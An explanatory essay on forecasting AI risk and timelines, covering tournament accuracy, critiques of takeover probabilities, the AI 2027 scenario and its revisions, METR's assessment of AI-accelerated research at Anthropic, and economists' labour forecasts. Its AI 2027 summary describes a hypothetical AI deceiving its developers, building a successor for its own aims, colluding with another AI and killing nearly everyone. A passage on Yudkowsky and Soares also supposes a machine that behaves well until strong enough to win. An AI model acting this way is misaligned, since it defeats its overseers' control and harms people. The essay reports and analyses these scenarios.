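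Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than two simple baselines, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change baseline, but it did not beat the trend baseline.

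### What short-run accuracy shows about 2100

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on short-run forecasts with their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This weakens a common argument for the lower numbers, that the people with the best records see less danger. More worried people cannot cite their records as support either.

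The institute compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their opinions, not with their long-run accuracy, which nobody will know until 2100. The result therefore does not show that short-run skill is useless for judging the distant future. If good forecasters divide evenly between two opinions, one half may still be much closer to the truth.

A weak link could also have gone unnoticed. Thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly, particularly among people who are all fairly good. If skill explained only a quarter of the variation in scores and luck explained the rest, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.1, which is too small to be statistically significant among 169 people.

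Most importantly, the participants most and least concerned about AI gave similar answers to 45 short-run questions. If both sides expect the same things by 2025, what happens by then has a likelihood ratio near 1 and would barely favour either side's view of 2100. Questions on which they disagree would be more useful, and conditional trees, which some forecasters now use, are a way to look for them.

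The results on AI do bear on the risk indirectly, because they suggest that the superforecasters underestimated the speed of progress. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance, against the experts' 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 the existence of artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human abilities across all kinds of tasks. They said that their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 would more than quadruple if such AI, or AI that transformed the economy, arrived by 2070. By their own reasoning, a reader who now expects it by 2070 should use at least 1.5% instead of 0.38%. That is still half of the experts' figure, so most of the remaining gap must come from disagreement about what the machines would do and how people would respond.

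### How skill fades

Carlsmith was forecasting 49 years ahead, and the tournament's participants were forecasting 78 years ahead. The longest good record for comparison is Tetlock and colleagues' study of forecasts up to 25 years ahead. In that study, specialists beat non-specialists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not border changes, where error also grew faster.

The difference may arise because a nuclear weapons programme takes years and leaves traces that specialists can follow, while borders often change after a sudden political collapse. By analogy, specialist knowledge should help most with Carlsmith's first three steps, since laboratories develop AI over years and publish some of their results. It should help less with steps 4 and 5, which depend on how machines and governments behave in an unprecedented crisis. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree most on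 steps 4 and 5, apart from the value judgment in step 6.

Tetlock and colleagues also recalculated the scores as if certain events had occurred. If Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, the specialists' lead would have been larger, and if a nuclear war had broken out, their lead would have disappeared. A single rare event can therefore change who appears to have skill, even with 25 years of data.

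### Whether the numbers are any use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability of a machine takeover. Forecasters can sometimes estimate a probability from how often similar events have happened, as insurers do, or calculate it from a well-tested theory. Neither is possible for a machine takeover, so forecasters must rely on personal judgment, and nobody can measure a person's skill at judging events this rare.

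The tournament's numbers support the point about skill. If AI has not caused human extinction by 2100, the Brier penalty will be 0.0009 for a forecast of 3% and 0.00001 for the superforecasters' 0.38%. The first forecast gave survival a 97% chance and the second gave it 99.62%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.03 in favour of the superforecasters. Seventy-eight years without extinction would therefore tell us almost nothing about which group had been right, and if extinction did happen, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

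Temperament may also affect the answers. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society differ mainly in their assumptions about history and technological change, and only partly over technical facts. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, who attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to disposition and said he was "mildly depressed" himself. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to do so for pandemics and nuclear war, which fits this explanation.

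People who refuse to give a number still have to judge the risk. A government that spends nothing on preventing a takeover is treating the risk as negligible, whether or not it has written down a probability. Carlsmith accepted that his steps were too vague for a prediction market and asked readers to treat his numbers as very tentative. He published them because a phrase like "significant risk" hides disagreement, and his critics were able to say which of the six numbers they rejected.

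How precise the probability must be depends on the decision. Superforecasters and experts in the tournament disagreed about the probability, but both ranked AI as a priority for additional spending, so a decision about funding safety research might be the same at 0.4% as at 3%. Halting AI development for decades would impose enormous costs, and the decision to do so could easily depend on which figure is right. Estimates this unstable can justify cheap precautions much more easily than expensive ones.

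In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil make a different complaint, mainly about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published the same year. They object that the book's case rests on analogies and stories that no observation could refute before the disaster itself. For example, if a dangerous machine would behave well until it was strong enough to win, good behaviour today is no evidence of safety. The three founded Mechanize, a company that helps AI developers automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion, but that has no bearing on whether the objection is right.

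The objection that a forecast cannot be tested applies to some machine-control forecasts more than others. A claim can be true even if nobody can test it in time, and a confident prediction that people will keep control is also hard to test in advance. But anyone who treats both good and bad behaviour as signs of danger is no longer letting evidence affect their view. It is more reasonable to treat good behaviour from weak systems as slight evidence of safety, and to give it more weight when a system has had a real opportunity to gain power and has not taken it.

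Carlsmith's version is easier to test because he expected "a good number of warning shots" before the most damaging failures, and his fourth step has a threshold in dollars. If companies gave capable AI agents wide powers for ten years and nothing worse than minor incidents followed, his estimate should fall. If AI systems seeking power caused $100 billion of damage and governments did little in response, it should rise. Soares would learn less from either outcome because he doubts there will be much of a stage between harmless and unstoppable.

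## AI 2027, a scenario with numbers

Carlsmith gave each step towards machine control a probability but no date more precise than 2070. AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives a month for almost every step. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander wrote much of the text. The project also published five research appendices and the code for a model that forecasts when AI will automate programming. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

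### The story and its two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses its own AI systems to speed up AI research. In early 2026 the company's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would with human researchers alone. In February 2027 China steals its best model. In March OpenBrain has a system that programs better than its best engineers, and the company's algorithms improve four times as fast as they would without AI. By September another system outperforms its best researchers and makes a year's progress in about a week.

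OpenBrain's staff then find signs that this system has been deceiving them. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to stop using it, with a Chinese rival only months behind. In the "race" ending, they keep using it. The system builds a successor to serve its own aims, the American and Chinese machines make a deal, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

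In the "slowdown" ending, the committee returns to an older system and builds safer systems whose reasoning people can read. These develop into a superintelligence that obeys its makers. Machines do most of the work and people live well, but few people have any say. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes rule by a "double-digit number" of technology oligarchs and members of the US government, and calls it "technofeudalism". This ending is therefore close to a leisure forecast, while the other is a machine-control forecast.

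In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another author, explained why the scenario is so detailed. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. He said that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but that a specific hypothesis can be valuable even if it is unlikely.

### From a time horizon to a date

One of the model's two methods starts from a measurement by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. METR gives AI systems programming and research tasks and estimates how long a human expert needs for each one. It then fits a curve of success rate against task length. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The AI 2027 model uses the 80% horizon, which is shorter because it requires a higher success rate. Task length is measured in human time, so a system with a three-hour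 horizon may finish a three-hour task in minutes.

Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts very different tests on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single test can show a long trend, because models soon get nearly everything right on it. METR combined questions that take a programmer 1 to 30 seconds with projects that can take an expert eight hours. This let it draw one trend line from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to the models of 2025.

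The slope of the line depends on its starting year and on the tasks used. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the doubling time of the 50% horizon.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
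| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR has little data on long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on 5 of those. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729.

The forecaster then has to guess what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, because nobody can measure this in advance. For the 2025 model, Lifland chose ten years of human work and a colleague chose a month and a half. The two figures are more than six doublings apart, or about two years if the horizon doubles every four months.

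Suppose that the best system had an 80% horizon of 3 hours in May 2026, and that it needs 2,000 hours, about one working year. The number of doublings is

log₂(2,000 ÷ 3) ≈ 9.4.

If every doubling takes 4 months, the system gets there in 38 months, in July 2029. At 5.5 months each it takes 52 months, until September 2030. But the authors also thought that doublings might get shorter, and gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each one takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *T* months, *n* doublings then take

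*T* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months.

With *T* = 4 and *n* = 9.4 this is 25 months, which gives June 2028.

| Horizon needed | Doublings | 4 months each | 5.5 months each | First 4 months, then 10% shorter each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours (1 year) | 9.4 | 38 months | 52 months | 25 months |
| 6,000 hours (3 years) | 11.0 | 44 months | 60 months | 27 months |
| 20,000 hours (10 years) | 12.7 | 51 months | 70 months | 30 months |

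These figures assume that research continues at its present pace. The model also includes feedback, because AI that writes good code speeds up the research that produces better AI. If AI makes research 1.25 times as fast during the first half of the 38 months' work and twice as fast during the second half, the 38 months shrink to 25. The same feedback applied to the curve with shrinking doublings cuts 25 months to 16, which gives September 2027. Together, the assumptions of shrinking doublings and feedback move the date almost two years earlier, using the same data.

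### Why the curve matters more than the data

In the example, the two curves that start with a 4-month doubling time are nearly the same at first. After a year, the curve with a constant doubling time reaches 24 hours and the one with a shrinking doubling time reaches 31. The top of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 was more than four times the bottom, so measurements that uncertain could not distinguish the two curves. After two years the curves reach about 190 and 1,250 hours, a gap wide enough to measure, but by then the forecast is much less useful.

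The shrinking curve also reaches infinity after 40 months, whatever the starting point, as ability does in Good's explosion when improvement feeds on itself strongly enough. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal made this the main point of a long critique of the code in June 2025. The published model began at 15 minutes with a first doubling of 4.5 months, so the horizon became infinite after 45 months. Even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a required horizon of a trillion years, the curve would produce superhuman programmers before the end of 2029. When another reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's median date moved only to 2035, and its most likely date was still in 2026.

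titotal accepted that an equation that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years, but he complained that AI 2027 gave little reason for choosing this one. On its curve, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes over a third less time than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. AI 2027 argued that long tasks need few skills that shorter ones do not. He thought the reverse was more likely for language models, which learn from examples, because people have published far more examples of short tasks. AI 2027 also cited the faster trend since 2024, but a one-time jump to a faster steady rate would fit that trend equally well.

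He also found that the model treated the starting horizon and the 10% as certain, although the 10% was one of the inputs that mattered most. The authors had also argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, but this weakens their case because it makes progress look faster than it is.

Lifland checked the critique for errors before it was published. He disagreed with titotal about method, but agreed to drop the argument about release dates and let the 10% vary in a new version. By August 2026 he had gone further in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which said that the horizon method had "huge weaknesses" because nobody knew what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be, and people disagreed strongly about the shape of the curve.

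The forecasters had also published a mistaken graph of the horizon, with a curve that rose faster than the model's central forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared METR's later measurements with both curves and found that progress was 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the 2025 model and 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. The match with the central run is a success for the forecast, but it is not evidence that doubling times were shrinking, because the model's two types of curve, starting from 15 minutes, would have reached about 60 and 65 minutes after nine months.

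### The most likely year and the middle year

Alexander suggested reading AI 2027 as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like", meaning that the team saw about a 20% chance of things going that fast or faster. Many readers instead took it as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2027 when the team began writing in 2024, but it had moved to 2028 by publication. Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten explained that the team kept 2027 because it was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying.

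When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median. Suppose someone gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 17% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and spreads the remaining 46% over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and the event has only a 25% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

AI 2027 was written by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next, which probably made its timeline even faster. One reader pointed out that this method makes the ending come too early. Suppose a step could finish at any moment and takes a year on average. Its single most likely finishing time is right at the start. Three such steps in a row are most likely to take about two years in total, but a story that gives each step its most likely time would finish all three immediately.

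This affects how much credit or blame the authors should get. A forecaster who gave a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion by the end of 2027 receives a Brier penalty of 0.04 if it doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. By Alexander's description, the authors expected the date in AI 2027 to prove too early, which readers can't tell from the title.

### Grades for 2025

AI 2027 included many dated numbers, so its authors could check them within a year. They compared how fast each quantity had moved with the scenario's pace, and in February 2026 they concluded that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

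| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Central run of the model | 1.04 times that pace |

The programming score was the clearest miss. It was 72% when the authors wrote the scenario, and models gained 2.5 of the 13 points that the scenario called for. The authors judged computing power to be mostly on pace, but thought no company had yet done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. They also graded the scenario's descriptions. As predicted, computer-using assistants appeared in 2025 but struggled to find users, and coding agents started to change programmers' work. The scenario also had people giving those agents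 instructions through workplace chat programs, but few did.

The 65% figure depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo's preferred methods gave 58% to 66%, but counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By July 2026 more data had raised their figure to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%. They also listed misses for 2026, including the Chinese government's merger of its AI companies into one national effort, which happens by the middle of that year in the story but had not happened in reality.

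An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, reported that everything due by August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, and concluded that the world was only about a month behind. The scenario was then less than half a year old, so a month was a large share of the time covered. Taking six months to cover five is 83% of the predicted pace, which is better than 65%, though the gap is smaller than a one-month delay suggests.

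The average may also hide the number that matters most. The explosion in the story depends on AI speeding up AI research, and Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' estimate, this had reached only 17% of what they had predicted. The blog argued that the 65% mainly reflected measures such as test scores and data centres. One author replied that AI companies' revenue, a sign that customers find the systems useful, had since risen above the prediction. The research shortfall arose partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. As a result, their estimate for the end of that year was about what they had originally assumed for the beginning.

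Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated programming to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, they moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Three revisions in 2026

The team replaced the 2025 model around the turn of the year and began to publish regular updates. Its forecast dates changed most visibly for two milestones, the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher. A leading company has an automated coder if it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A company has a superhuman AI researcher if it would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

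| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| About January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

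Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained the April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. METR's new tasks and newly tested models showed a faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

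In the worked example, these two changes shorten the forecast from 60 months to 38. About 16 of the 22 months come from the doubling time and 6 from the lower requirement. Anyone can check the doubling time against METR's data, but the change in the requirement was based on impressions.

An August update added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on uplift, which is how many times as fast programmers work with AI as without it. The uplift method assumes that the gain, defined as uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the gain at 5 months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the method forecasts an automated coder in May 2028.

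All three methods gave him similar dates, which the authors called "a somewhat encouraging sign". The agreement is only somewhat encouraging because the same person chose the inputs for each method. They said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but might have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland's own 80% range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

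Estimates of uplift also varied widely. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at a factor of 4 on average, while a METR study of programmers had found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, judged it very unlikely that AI was as useful to the company as having its staff do everything four times as fast. In May METR criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions in Anthropic's surveys, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

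### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports that most of the staff who worked on it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

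The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure includes models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three of them between July and October.

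METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It was much less certain of its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR saw no obstacle likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the work and it had little confidence in the current one.

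Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and to avoid helping other developers it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR conceded that the public must therefore rely on its judgment more than is ideal. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that many of the conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

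METR's access did show that Anthropic's earlier public account had been too cautious. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document the company called a speed-up of more than 2 plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In a companion review of the company's risk report, METR thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

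Some public evidence pointed the same way. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In July METR estimated the researchers' uplift at more than 2 under every standard economic model it tried, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. In April Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but it attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers could have made that improvement in method without AI's help.

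METR listed several reasons why its figure might be too high, and Chan and Huamani report two of them in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The speed-up might apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, and Anthropic's earlier progress might look slower than it was. But METR also warned that it could be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen recently and the index had sometimes understated the models' effect on real work.

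### The November forecast and its critics

Five days later the AI Futures Project moved its dates again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. They estimated that this was five months ahead of AI 2027, on the measure where real progress had lagged furthest behind the scenario. In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development, and gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI that could do all white-collar work before 2028.

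They reached these dates in several ways. The simplest extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. They also ran their existing model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In half of those runs, a superhuman researcher appeared by February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later.

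Filtering is a reasonable way to update a model, but it works badly when the model gave the observation very little probability. The surviving runs are unusual, and their dates may mean little if the model was wrong in some other way. The forecasters could not establish why the model had been wrong, and said they published quickly because the subject was urgent. Their methods also rely on much of the same evidence, since most of them use Anthropic's data about its own research.

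The size of the update depends heavily on a measurement for which METR gave a wide range. If Anthropic's progress has sped up only 1.3-fold and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is about 1.24-fold. November would then be no surprise relative to the forecast of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who had expected a speed-up between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

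Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the forecasters had moved in the right direction but that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and said he would be surprised, though not shocked, if there was nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thought much of the change was people making updates they should have made earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting similar things for months.

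Others had doubted that the acceleration was large. In May, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year. It expected this growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 because the share of computing that companies spend on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, had been rising rapidly and could not keep rising at the same rate.

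### Learning or looseness

A forecaster who uses evidence well cannot predict the direction of the next revision, since anyone who expects to move a date earlier next month should move it earlier now. The team's record on this test is mixed. Kokotajlo's dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, unlike a prediction that always stays twenty years away. But three revisions in a row moved the dates earlier in 2026, which supports Mowshowitz's complaint that the team was reacting too slowly.

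The forecasting is also somewhat loose. The team cut the required horizon by two thirds because one model was impressive, and it changed the headline milestone between August and November. A team that can adjust its inputs, methods and target could arrive at almost any date. But this team named each change, left its old forecasts in public, and graded itself on numbers it had fixed in April 2025, including those that made it look bad.

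Most of the revisions therefore look like responses to new evidence, but the November one was larger than the public evidence supports. In August Lifland gave an automated coder a 10% chance by June 2027, and a superhuman researcher would normally come later. If he gave the researcher about 15% by the end of 2027, raising that to 50% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 6. A precise measurement of 1.7 might be that strong. The actual estimate is weaker because it could be as low as 1.24 and rests mostly on evidence that readers cannot see, so a figure below 50% is easier to defend.

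The forecast comes due within thirteen months, but it applies only if there is no "substantial deliberate slowdown". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down in September. Unless the authors say in advance how much of a slowdown would cancel the forecast, they and their critics could end up arguing about whether it failed if the predicted events don't happen in 2027.

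## Will work become optional? Economists' and company leaders' forecasts

People may keep working even if AI can do all white-collar work within a few years, as the AI Futures Project thinks possible. Some company leaders expect that within twenty years nobody will need a job, while most economists expect the economy of 2050 to look much like today's.

### Company leaders' forecasts

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, predicted at a US–Saudi investment forum on 19 November 2025 that millions of robots would make work optional within 10 to 20 years (Fortune, 2025). He compared having a job to growing vegetables in the garden, which is harder than buying them but which some people enjoy. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Said Work Will Be 'Optional' In The Coming Years* adds that he expected a "universal high income" to end poverty, after "a lot of trauma and disruption".

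Musk was vague about when work would become optional, saying "maybe it's 10, 20 years or something like that", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades*. By the start of December he was saying "less than 20 years", Coacci (2025) reports in *Forget the four-day workweek, Elon Musk predicts you won’t have to work*. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, called the timeline unrealistic because of technological and economic hurdles, according to *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional* on the news page of her school, Penn SP2.

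Work is already optional for people with enough money, so Musk's forecast needs a stricter test. One test is whether an American adult with no savings could refuse every job in 2045 and still have the income of a typical household today, about $80,000 a year. Another is whether most people of working age have stopped working, as the comparison with vegetable gardens suggests. The two tests could give different answers, because people might keep jobs they no longer needed. Musk also said that money would become irrelevant, in which case nobody could check whether everyone had a high income.

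*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) quotes three other leaders who warned in 2025 about AI's effect on jobs.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Date | What would count as its coming true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, Tesla | Work is optional | 2035 to 2045 | Adults with no savings can refuse every job and keep a typical income |
| Musk, Tesla | A universal high income | None of its own | Every adult receives such an income without conditions |
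| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI could push unemployment to 10–20% | 2030 | The official rate reaches 10%, mainly because of AI |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "Whole classes of jobs" disappear as wealth grows | None | Several large occupations almost vanish |
| Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase | AI "will eliminate jobs" | None | Almost any loss of jobs to AI |

Amodei's forecast is the easiest to check because governments publish unemployment figures every month. But he presented it as something AI could do, so a rate of 6% in 2030 would not strictly contradict him. It is also not a forecast of leisure, since unemployed people are looking for work. Musk, Altman and Amodei all run companies that gain if investors believe AI will soon do most work, though this doesn't make their forecasts wrong.

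### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues, including Philip Tetlock, surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Respondents took about eight hours on average to answer.

The sample of economists is weaker than it sounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, calls them "leading economists", but only two came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel prizewinners, that the researchers tried to recruit. About 3% of the experts they invited completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger and less often cited than those invited. The researchers adjusted for experience and region, but this changed the results little.

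The researchers described three scenarios for what AI might be able to do as cheaply and reliably as people by 2030. The scenarios do not cover whether anyone would use it.

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student, and unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and self-driving taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
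- **Rapid:** AI is better than people at most mental and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

Economists gave average probabilities of 39% to slow progress, 47% to moderate progress and 14% to rapid progress. Superforecasters gave 45% to slow progress and 13% to rapid progress, and the public gave 41% and 18%. The company staff and policy researchers, whom the study groups together as AI experts, gave 62% to moderate or rapid progress, almost the same as the economists' 61%.

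Each participant then forecast the economy based on their own view of how AI would develop, and again assuming that each scenario had come true. The table gives the economists' median answers.

| Measure (United States) | Recent level | 2030 | 2030 if rapid | 2050 | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, five-year average | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
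| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Share of output paid to workers | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

The groups' forecasts differed less than the public debate suggests. The next table gives each group's expectation for 2050, then its forecast for that year if progress is rapid.

| Group | GDP growth | Adults in the labour force | Wealth of the richest 10% |
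|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5%, 3.5% | 58.3%, 55.0% | 75%, 80% |
| AI experts | 3.0%, 5.3% | 60.0%, 54.0% | 75%, 80% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5%, 4.0% | 58.2%, 54.6% | 74.5%, 75% |
| Public | 2.8%, 4.5% | 60.0%, 57.7% | 75%, 80% |

For the rapid column, economists were told to suppose that machines outdo people at most tasks by 2030. Surprisingly, they still expected more than half of adults to be working or looking for work twenty years later. With slow progress they expected 59.2%, about four percentage points more, a difference of roughly 10 million people. In the rapid case they also expected unemployment of only 6%, far below Amodei's range, and slightly lower life satisfaction than today.

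They wrote that they expected so little because electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity, power plants and data centres take years to build, and an ageing population and trade wars would slow growth. Some economists also thought unrest or a mass exit from work might reduce output if AI progressed very fast.

The median forecasts don't show how uncertain the economists were. Assuming rapid progress, the typical economist gave an 80% range of 45.5% to 61% for labour force participation in 2050. When the researchers pooled all the economists' forecasts, they found about a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people had left work. Multiplying this by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives about a 2% chance that rapid progress happens and participation falls that low.

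The researchers accept that these forecasts may also stick too closely to historical data, which the survey screen displayed prominently. Every group's median was far below the 30% annual growth that some writers on AI think possible.

### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Before the survey, a common explanation for these differences was that forecasters agree about economics but disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the economists' forecasts, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Some of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty, and some from differences between economists. Both kinds can concern which scenario will happen or what the economy will do within a scenario.

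| Source of the spread in economists' forecasts | GDP growth, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the economy within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

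The economists disagreed far more about the economic effects of capable AI than about how soon it would arrive. But most of the spread in growth forecasts came from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement among them.

The raw answers show why the last row is so small. A quarter of the economists put the chance of rapid progress at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more. They expected growth in 2030 to be only about one percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it, so moving from 6.7% to 20% raises expected growth by about 0.13 points. The middle half of their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a much larger gap of 1.6 points.

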